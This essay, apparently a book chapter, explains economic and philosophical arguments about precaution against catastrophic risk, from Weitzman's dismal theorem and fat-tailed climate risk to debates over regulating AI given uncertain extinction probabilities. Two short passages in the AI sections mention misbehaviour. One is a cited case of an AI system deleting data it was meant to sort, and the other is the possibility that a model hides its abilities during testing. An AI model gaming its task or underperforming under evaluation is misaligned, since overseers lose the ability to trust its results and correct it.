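Weitzman started with *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought it was probably between 2°C and 4.5°C, but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman pooled 22 studies and took them to imply a 5% chance of more than 7°C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming soils and permafrost would release, and settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude", and the science behind them is now almost twenty years old, but the theorem does not depend on their exact values.

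It depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink. A distribution has a *fat tail* if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow more extreme. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a fat one. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2010) compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century. They give nearly the same probability of reaching 4.5°C but very different probabilities of higher temperatures.

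| Warming of at least | Probability with a thin tail | Probability with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Weitzman thought the tail should be fat because nobody knows the true distribution. If scientists are sure that the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but have to estimate its width from limited evidence, they should average over all the possible widths. The widest curves contribute nearly all the probability of extreme outcomes, and the average has a fat tail even though every curve in it has a thin one. More evidence helps, but extreme events are so rare that no finite record is enough to settle how rare they are.

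The other half of the argument concerns *marginal utility*, the value to people of a little extra consumption. Economists often assume that when consumption is C, marginal utility is

C^(−η),

where η measures aversion to risk and a common choice is 2. Someone who has lost half her consumption then values an extra dollar four times as much as before. If she has lost 90%, she values it 100 times as much, and if she has lost 99%, 10,000 times. There is no upper limit.

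Pindyck combines the two halves in a simple model. Warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, so 10°C of warming destroys 91% of it. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth (1 + T)² times what it is worth today. With the thin tail, this multiple averages 13. With the fat tail, it grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the average is infinite. Any policy that would save even a little consumption in the hottest futures then has an infinite expected benefit, and society should give up nearly everything it has to pay for it.

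The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the catastrophe worth minus 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%, and each further catastrophe is ten times worse and half as likely as the one before. The expected losses are then 1, 5, 25, 125 and so on without end. An official who considers only the first catastrophe values permission at 8.99 and permits the technology. If she includes the second, the value falls to about 4 and she still permits it. If she includes the third, it falls to about minus 21 and she bans it.

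### What the theorem assumes

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which he set out more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). A fat tail alone isn't enough for the theorem to hold. If each catastrophe in the running example were ten times worse than the one before but twenty times less likely, the tail would still be fat, but the expected losses would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to only 2. Permission would therefore be worth about 8, however far into the tail the official looked.

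The theorem also requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this absurd, because a society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the world, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Critics of maximin had likewise complained that it lets any possibility of the worst outcome decide the matter. Expected-utility reasoning has this fault only when someone assumes that the possible loss is unlimited.

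Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history. He examined ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of those periods. The deepest falls came mostly from wars and turmoil in commodity prices. Larger falls were rarer, by enough to keep expected marginal utility finite at a risk aversion of 2. But this is weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, because a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive their aid. The most extreme observations in his main sample also came from Liberia alone.

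Nordhaus's objections to the climate figures are stronger. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, which gives an imprecise study as much influence as a precise one. Combining studies based on independent evidence should narrow the range. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that climate sensitivity is at most about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated that argument and wrote that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows a comparable limit on the harm such temperatures would do.

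Pindyck instead put a limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. Zero consumption usually means death, he reasoned, and people place a very large but finite value on avoiding death. In the next table, which uses his model, the value of an extra unit stops rising at some level of warming. The table shows the average value of an extra unit, compared with 1 today.

| Worth stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
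|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

Any limit removes the infinity. If the limit is below about 10°C, the thin tail even justifies more spending than the fat one, because Pindyck's thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely. The chance of warming by 2°C or more is 36% with the thin tail and 23% with the fat one.

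Pindyck also pointed out that societies face other possible catastrophes besides climate change. Suppose a society would pay 10% of its income to avoid a climate catastrophe if it faced no other. If it faces twelve such dangers, including nuclear terrorism and a highly contagious virus, it cannot spend 120% of its income on them. The other dangers make the future look poorer, which raises the value of protecting what is left. But unless there are only a few of them, the limited budget matters more, and the society will pay less to avoid each one. A rule that calls for unlimited spending on every such danger gives a government no way to divide its money among them.

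### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called infinity "a side show". He wrote that anyone can remove it, as he had in 2009 by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum. His main objection was that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit, and hardly any evidence can settle that. Pindyck's table supports this objection, since with the fat tail, moving the limit from 5°C to 15°C more than doubles the value of a unit saved.

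Weitzman derived his own minimum from the *value of a statistical life*, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. For an individual he put it at roughly 100 times a year's consumption. The end of civilisation would presumably be worse than one death per person, since it also removes everyone who might have lived later, so the figure for a whole society should be higher. Call it L. With risk aversion of 2, the share of its consumption that a society would give up to remove a probability q of such an end is

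qL / (1 + qL).

For a probability of 0.5%, the share is 33% if L is 100, 83% if L is 1,000 and 98% if L is 10,000. All three shares are finite, but no government could use them to set a budget.

The harm from extreme warming is just as uncertain. According to Weitzman, a standard economic model of the climate put the loss from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. Over two centuries, that is the difference between growing 1.9% a year and growing 2%. Pindyck's model puts the loss at 91%. Weitzman cites a physiological study in which warming of 11°C or 12°C would leave more than half of today's population in places where heat could sometimes kill within hours. The study makes 19% look much too low, but it doesn't establish any other figure.

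Nordhaus and Pindyck were right that the theorem gives no reason for unlimited spending, but Weitzman was also right that an analyst who leaves out the extremes has settled much of the question in advance. The economist John Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that about half of the expected loss from climate change, or even more, comes from the tail. He notes that people routinely insure against "extremely unlikely" events, which the climate panel defines as those with a probability below 5%, such as a car crash in a given year. A finite calculation can include such a tail, and it will usually justify more caution than one based on the most likely outcome.

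Weitzman wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to publish results for several assumptions about the extremes and to do more research on the extremes than on refining the middle of the range. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Pindyck thought that if a threat is close to existential and not wildly improbable, and people can do something about it, they should act without needing a cost-benefit analysis.

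Waiting for better evidence is less attractive here than it was for the colliders. Weitzman cites calculations that if carbon dioxide rose to 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution. By the time people learned that they faced an extreme outcome, they could do little to reverse it quickly.

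### Harm that spreads and harm that stays put

Weitzman's theorem is about how large a loss might be. In 2014 the writer and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors argued that some losses also differ in kind. They defined *ruin* as harm from which there is no recovery, and which therefore ends every later opportunity. They accepted ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, and reserved the precautionary principle for harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through a connected system until it reaches everything. Where such ruin is possible, they argued, neither a low probability nor a large benefit justifies taking the risk.

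Averages can mislead when ruin is possible. For example, a gambler starts with $100 and repeatedly bets all her money, at even money, on a coin toss she has a 60% chance of winning. Each toss multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2, so after 20 tosses it is about $3,800, but she has only one chance in 27,000 of having any money left. The average covers many possible gamblers, nearly all of them broke and a very few enormously rich, so it describes one gambler's prospects poorly. Humanity is in the position of the single gambler, because there are no other humanities to average with.

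This counts against maximising expected dollars, but less against maximising expected utility, because someone who thinks $100 million is far less than a million times as good as $100 will refuse to stake everything.

We can test the distinction between local and systemic harm in a similar way. Suppose 100 regions each permit a technology that has an independent 0.5% chance of destroying the region that uses it. The average loss is half a region, and there is practically no chance of losing all 100. Now suppose the harm can spread, so that there is a 0.5% chance of losing all 100 regions together. The average loss is still half a region. Anyone who compares only average losses will treat the two cases alike. Taleb and his colleagues were right to think this a mistake, because only the first kind of disaster leaves survivors who can rebuild.

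An expected-value reasoner can correct the mistake by giving the loss of all 100 regions much more than 100 times the weight of losing one. She will then be far more cautious about the technology that spreads, but she will still accept it if the chance of disaster is small enough. Taleb and his colleagues would not accept it even then. To justify this, they would have to treat ruin as infinitely bad, and would then face the same problem as Jonas whenever a ban also carried some risk of ruin. They avoided this problem by applying the principle only to certain technologies, so their argument depends heavily on which ones qualify.

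### The test of genetically modified crops

Their main example was genetically modified crops. They argued that engineered genes can spread beyond the field and that nobody can recall them. Traditional breeding and natural selection make small changes in one place, where failures die out before they spread. Engineers can move genes between distant species, and farmers may then plant the result across the world within a few years. Taleb and his colleagues did not think the principle applied to small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would damage only one region.

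Weitzman had considered the same crops in 2009 and reached the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that countless combinations of genes have already arisen over millions of years, and that only the fittest have survived. Plants bred for traits useful to people are therefore unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Hard-to-kill weeds had so far been a minor problem for farmers, and breeders could add genes that stop a crop from reproducing. He judged a biotechnology disaster "extremely unlikely" and a climate disaster "only" very unlikely.

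His argument addresses the fear that engineered genes will take over in the wild, but not the danger that a crop planted everywhere might fail everywhere at once. That danger comes from uniformity, which conventional breeding can also produce. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the hybrids, none of them genetically engineered, shared an inherited weakness. The damage was neither worldwide nor irreversible, and farmers recovered quickly by planting other seed.

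Advocates of the ruin argument can answer, correctly, that a good record so far proves little about a rare disaster. They can also say that a ban does not risk ruin, because hunger, though terrible, is local and better food distribution can relieve it. This second reply is the most useful part of their position because it answers the charge that precaution forbids everything.

But a government must first decide that the crop risks ruin, and that requires an explanation of how a gene that can spread could destroy the food supply. Physicists laid out the steps of such an explanation for strangelets, then looked for evidence against each one. For modified crops, the ruin argument relies mainly on the complexity of living systems. That is a reason to study the crops and introduce them gradually, but it would apply just as well to new crops from conventional breeding or to plants brought from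 another continent.

The dispute reached the courts in the Philippines, where the Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle in 2015 to stop field trials of a genetically modified aubergine. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, calls this the first time any court had made the principle a decisive reason to act against such crops. Read, who was one of Taleb's co-authors, reports that the ruling's defenders drew on recent work on the principle, while scientists in the Philippines and America called the ruling "anti-science". The following year the court set the ruling aside as moot because the trials had already ended, so it never settled whether the principle justified the ban.

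### The same risk, taken fifty times

Ruin is especially worrying when people take a risk repeatedly. If each use of a technology has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each use of a technology carries the same independent risk p of catastrophe, the chance of getting through n uses safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 0.5% per use, this chance falls faster than many people expect, to about 61% after 100 uses.

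| Number of uses | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22.2% |
| 139 | 50.2% |
| 500 | 91.8% |

Taleb and his colleagues concluded that a society that keeps accepting small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. That follows if the risks stay the same size and have separate causes, but neither is guaranteed. If engineers halve the risk after every use, starting from 0.5%, the total never reaches 1%. If there is a 0.5% chance that any use of the technology would cause ruin, and it is otherwise harmless, fifty uses carry the same 0.5% risk as one. A government therefore needs to know whether each further use adds a separate risk.

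### One act or the whole series

Where the risks do add up, they are a problem for any rule with a threshold. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised the problem in *Time for Caution* (2022). Most precautionary principles apply once a possible harm is sufficiently likely and severe. A single act may fall below that threshold while the series it belongs to is far above it. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has applied the problem to successive AI systems. She points out that the principle itself does not specify whether an official should judge the single act or the series.

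Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and she is considering fifty uses of a technology that each carry a 0.5% risk. She permits all fifty if she judges them one at a time, but forbids them if she judges them together, because their combined risk is 22%. Both decisions are equally faithful to the rule. Vredenburgh adds that the rule will probably favour going ahead with an act that has large benefits and adds very little risk.

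The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the whole series of uses. The regulator would then permit only 21 uses, with a total risk of just under 10%. Thoma argues that precautionary principles must constrain decisions over time in this way to work at all, but that they then encourage their own form of delay.

One reason is that real thresholds are vague. No law forbids a risk of exactly 10%, and if the limit is "unacceptable danger", no single use clearly crosses it. Like a smoker having one more cigarette, an official can always permit one more use and promise to stop soon.

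The other reason is that past risks no longer seem to matter. After 21 safe uses, the 22nd carries the same 0.5% risk as the first, so an official who only looks ahead has no more reason to forbid it than the first. Her successor will reason the same way about the 23rd. To keep to the original plan, they would have to count dangers they have already survived.

A regulator can reduce the problem by limiting the total risk for the whole series and dividing it up in advance. To keep the total below 10% over fifty uses, she could limit each use to a risk of about 0.21%. But she has to know roughly how many uses there will be. If her successors permit a hundred, the total rises to about 19%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take such a long view, given their record on climate change.

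### Does expected value escape the problem?

Expected-value reasoning has no threshold of this kind, so it avoids most of the difficulty. Suppose the choice in the running example comes up every year for fifty years, with a 0.5% risk each time, and a catastrophe ends the series. Permitting the technology every year has an expected value of about 219, while banning it every year has a value of 50. Permitting it also has the higher expected value in any single year. An official who judges one year at a time therefore makes the same choice as one who plans for all fifty, provided both count everything at stake.

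An official can easily break that condition by counting only this year's costs and benefits, because a catastrophe in the first year also destroys the years that would have followed. In a single year, permission is worth 3.95 more than a ban. If the years to come are worth more than 790 in total, a 0.5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of more than 3.95, and the ban is better. She must also include the effect of her decision on later ones. If permitting the first use makes it politically impossible to refuse the next forty-nine, the first decision carries much more than a 0.5% risk.

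The harm itself may also depend on the total. Vredenburgh describes systems that grow more fragile as a technology spreads through them, like banks that hold a little less cash each year and look healthy until a shock arrives. Each step seems harmless by itself, but an official has to estimate how much it weakens the whole system. Rounding a tiny effect down to zero brings back the problem of scope, as one would expect from Stefánsson's results about negligible risks.

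An expected-value reasoner who has counted all the harms and benefits will ignore the dangers she has already survived, which is right if she knows the risk. She may also knowingly accept a 22% chance of catastrophe over fifty years because she expects fifty years of benefits. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify that chance will call this a failure of the method, but they then have to say which of the fifty uses they would have forbidden, when each was as safe and as useful as the one before.

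## 2023 to 2026: precaution when the risk from AI cannot be measured

Nobody knows how much risk each use of advanced AI carries, so a regulator cannot add up the total as they could for a technology with a known 0.5% risk per use. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies and several hundred researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, and the experts who have offered one disagree widely.

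### The experts' figures

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered in May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median answers:

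| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With the payoffs in the running example, every figure except 0.08% is above the 0.89% threshold, so an expected-value reasoner who accepted any of the others would ban the technology. If success were worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be 9%, and only the last figure would exceed it.

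Other surveys give different results, partly because their questions cover different events. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if policies did not change. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, either of which is far less severe than extinction.

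Some people who build AI give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at over 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) give two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

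*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold this policy view whether they estimated the risk at 1% or 50%.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of existential risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands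 of small impacts, but no such theory covers technical progress and politics. Or she can rely on her own judgement, but then other people need a reason to trust it.

Their main evidence that judgement is unreliable here is a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with training in forecasting and a strong record on other subjects, put it at 0.38%. In the running example, permission is worth about −20 at the experts' figure and about 6 at the superforecasters', so a government's decision would depend on which group it asked.

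Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to believe, because the usual scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between zero and one, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably.

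The problem is less hard than that figure suggests. Suppose both forecasters answered the same 1,100 questions, all about events with a chance below 1%. The rival would expect 11 of the events to happen and the perfect forecaster five or six, so the results would usually favour the perfect forecaster. But nobody has 1,100 questions about events that resemble extinction from AI, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over. Their conclusion about AI therefore still holds, although the scoring rules are not the main reason for it.

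Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to study it. They don't discuss why the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the numbers first. A reader commented on the essay that ignorance works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about probabilities.

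Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but forecasters rarely make clear what they expect governments and companies to do. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate cannot serve as p in the running example, where p is the risk if the government permits the technology.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities because others can use them to check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for forecasts of AI progress, which can be checked within a few years, but not for forecasts of extinction.

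In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. He recommends maximin for AI. He also thinks experts can estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then wipes people out. As precedents for these steps, he notes that computers surpass people at chess, that an AI system deleted the data it had been trained to sort quickly, and that many animals have died out after more capable species arrived.

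Multiplying the probabilities doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Someone who gives the three steps probabilities of 80%, 20% and 10% gets a combined probability of 1.6%, while someone who gives them 50%, 5% and 2% gets 0.05%. Both could cite Tokson's precedents, but only the first would ban the technology in the running example.

Tokson also writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers did so, depending on how the question was worded. His argument doesn't require a majority, though. Even rough estimates from a large minority of experts can show that a threat is realistic, and Gardiner's version of maximin needs no more evidence than that.

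### Does Knightian uncertainty exist?

Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that officials always have a probability to work with. Like the economist Milton Friedman, he thinks people behave as if they assigned a probability to every event, because they cannot avoid acting. For example, someone who insists that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still takes the subway to work, must think the chance is negligible.

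He adds a betting argument, which philosophers call a *Dutch book*. Suppose an official would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells her both tickets collects $110 and later pays out $100, so she is certain to lose $10. To avoid this, her prices must add up to $100, and such prices behave like probabilities.

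The argument shows that the bets she accepts should be consistent, but not that she must be willing to bet at every price. If she would buy the first ticket only for less than $1 and sell it only for more than $40, nobody can exploit her, and she has a range of probabilities instead of one. Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers can't refuse to bet, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but as with Harsanyi's free bets, one forced choice shows only that the chooser's probability is above or below some figure.

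Jon Elster objected to using such probabilities even where someone can extract them. Someone could persuade a political scientist to give odds on Norway being a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubted that anyone would consider acting on them. Sunstein agrees with Elster in his 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty. An observer could work out probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but he argues that this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and thinks that nobody has a basis for choosing.

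Phillips-Robins replies that bad estimates should be replaced with better ones, and that intuitions about precaution are just as prone to bias. This is good advice where more evidence is available, but months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed hardly anyone's mind. Much of the dispute is about words. Friedman was describing how people behave, and Sunstein is asking whether the evidence supports a number, so they can both be right. A government that has to decide about AI needs an answer to Sunstein's question, which Friedman's argument doesn't provide.

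Phillips-Robins is more convincing about using maximin in practice. Unless officials ignored outcomes below some minimum level of plausibility, they would have to reject a useful heart drug because of a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious side effect. They would probably want different minimums for a nuclear accident and an escaped virus, and he thinks they could set them only by using numbers. Maximin is also little help in preparing for a pandemic, since some chance of the worst case remains under every policy.

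He also thinks that when an analysis depends on a very small chance of an enormous loss, officials should not rely on the numbers alone but be able to explain in words why the policy makes sense. He proposed adding this to Circular A-4, the US government's instructions for analysing regulations. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated. Under that version, an agency that lacks data may consider postponing a decision to study the problem further, though it should also count the costs of delay. The circular covers only formal regulations by agencies, so Congress could ban an AI system without any such analysis.

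### Sunstein's two questions

Sunstein thinks agencies are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can often decide without knowing them exactly. One method is *break-even analysis*. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. Even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost, so the agency should adopt the rule. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits. The method fails if a technology is worth $900 million and its possible harms range up to human extinction, with unknown probabilities.

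For such cases, Sunstein asks how bad the worst outcome is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what a society would lose by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Someone following maximin would ban it. But a country would hardly notice the loss, so Sunstein would consider the opposite rule, *maximax*, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. He finds maximin much more attractive if lives are at stake in the worst case and avoiding it means giving up little. To apply this test, officials must roughly estimate how much better or worse the outcomes are, but not how likely they are.

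In the running example, the worst outcome of permission is 1,001 below the worst outcome of a ban, and a ban gives up a possible gain of 9. These numbers give the expected-value threshold, since 9 / (9 + 1,001) is about 0.89%. An official who can answer both of Sunstein's questions therefore already knows how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a ban to be worthwhile, and lacks only a view on whether it is that likely.

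Sunstein still rejects maximin as a general rule, because a country that followed it could spend its whole budget on catastrophes of unknown probability and have nothing left for terrible hazards that are 90% likely. Maximin does even worse than he suggests if the country faces ten equally bad catastrophes and can afford to remove only three. The worst case would stay the same, so maximin would give the country no reason to remove any of them. Sunstein prefers a rule closer to the one most people choose in experiments on sharing income, which is to raise the average as long as nobody falls below a decent minimum.

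Sunstein nevertheless ends the essay by arguing that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is genuinely possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples. He writes "so be it" if people end up taking too many precautions.

This is less of a change of mind than it may seem. In 2002 he attacked the precautionary principle for ignoring the harm that precautions do, but he had already accepted maximin for cases without probabilities, and he still wants officials to count the harm a precaution does. AI is an awkward example for him because he writes that removing its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. By his own second question, that loss is a reason not to follow maximin. His argument therefore supports safeguards that preserve most of those gains better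 than it supports a ban.

### Dangers nobody has listed

Sunstein's questions work only if officials can list the possible outcomes. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose a way to make decisions when that list may be incomplete.

In ordinary decision theory, a state of the world is either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a *degree of membership*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so an official can take one danger more seriously without taking anything else less seriously. Dominitz and Manski also add a *residual state* for everything that nobody has thought of. The official can't know what each option would be worth in that state, but she may be able to put limits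 on how much better one option would be than another.

Suppose she gives "safe" a degree of 0.998 and the known catastrophe 0.002. Weighted by these degrees, permission is better than a ban by

0.998 × 9 − 0.002 × 1,001 ≈ 6.98.

Suppose she also thinks that in the residual state, permission would be between 50 and 1,000 worse than a ban. Let m be the degree she gives to that state. The ban is definitely better if 50m is more than 6.98, that is, if m is above about 0.14. Permission is definitely better if 1,000m is less than 6.98, that is, if m is below about 0.007. Between these values, the weighted sum does not determine which is better. If she used a weighted form of minimax regret instead, she would ban the technology when m was above about 0.009.

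Dominitz and Manski found that weighting maximin in the same way doesn't work. If every outcome has a positive value, multiplying an impossible state's value by its degree of zero makes that state look like the worst case, so all the options tie.

Dominitz and Manski's case for precaution depends on assuming that surprises would be worse for the riskier option. They apply it to climate policy, where warming might exceed the forecasts of every existing model. The assumption is harder to defend for AI, because people who expect it to transform medicine think some of the surprises will be good. If permission might turn out better than a ban in the residual state, no value of m makes the ban definitely better by the weighted sum. Dominitz and Manski also admit that people may struggle to assign a degree to something they can't describe, and plan to test whether real decision-makers find the idea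 useful.

### Preparing for harm instead of preventing it

Because the risk from AI is unknown, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that help whatever it turns out to be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call for *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands by requiring licences or banning the open release of models. If someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to build one, a society that relied on nonproliferation may have no other defence.

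The running example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a government could permit the technology and spend 1 to reduce the loss in a catastrophe from 1,000 to 100. The expected value would be 9 − 110p, which is better than either banning the technology or permitting it without protection if p is between about 0.11% and 7.3%. The superforecasters, with an estimate of 0.38%, and the AI experts, with an estimate of 3%, could therefore agree on the policy while disagreeing about the risk.

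The case for these preparations depends on whether they would limit the damage. They might do so after a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, but recovery from extinction is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the loss of control over a superintelligent AI a speculative danger. They also concede that some of the measures they propose, such as encouraging open models, might make such an AI harder to control, so whether those measures help depends on what the risk turns out to be.

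In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that regulation based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. She prefers compensating people afterwards, including through insurance. This could work for ordinary accidents, but insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe of unknown probability, and after human extinction nobody would be left to compensate.

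In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan allow that precaution is sometimes justified. They want stronger reasons for a measure if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies that didn't directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. They are more open to testing models before release, because it could give hospitals, power companies and other defenders time to prepare. Since openly available models are only months behind the most capable ones, they argue that this time is useful only if governments spend it investing in defences.

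### How much risk, and who agreed to it?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and says a sensible passenger would refuse. AI companies offer much larger benefits, but they are risking eight billion lives and have hardly asked people whether they accept the risk.

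He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses is also what makes Pascal's mugging possible. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of continuing AI development, a limit Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". Aaronson reasons that humanity faces many other dangers, and that AI might save it from them.

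In the running example, this amounts to denying that the ban is safe. If a ban carried a 1.1% chance of an equally bad catastrophe that the technology would have prevented, the threshold for banning the technology would rise from 0.89% to about 2%. Someone who shares Aaronson's values but thinks the other dangers are smaller should therefore choose a lower figure.

Häggström won't name a figure of his own but judges the present risk to be well above 10%. He also warns against applying a limit like 2% to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

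Consent is difficult too. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology that affects everyone, hardly any such technology would be allowed. If a majority decides instead, the people it outvotes haven't consented. Häggström settles for democratic approval, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even then, voters in the United States, where the leading companies are, would be accepting a risk on behalf of the rest of the world.

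The proof he asks for may be impossible at present. As he points out, no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. Testers also have to work with a model before they know whether it is dangerous. Unless researchers solve these problems, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban, as it can under the Wingspread principle.

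Officials who apply the precautionary principle also have to choose whether to judge each release separately or all of them together. Vredenburgh points out that they can't avoid this choice by looking for a policy that is right either way, because judging releases separately is likely to favour going ahead, while judging them together is likely to favour caution.

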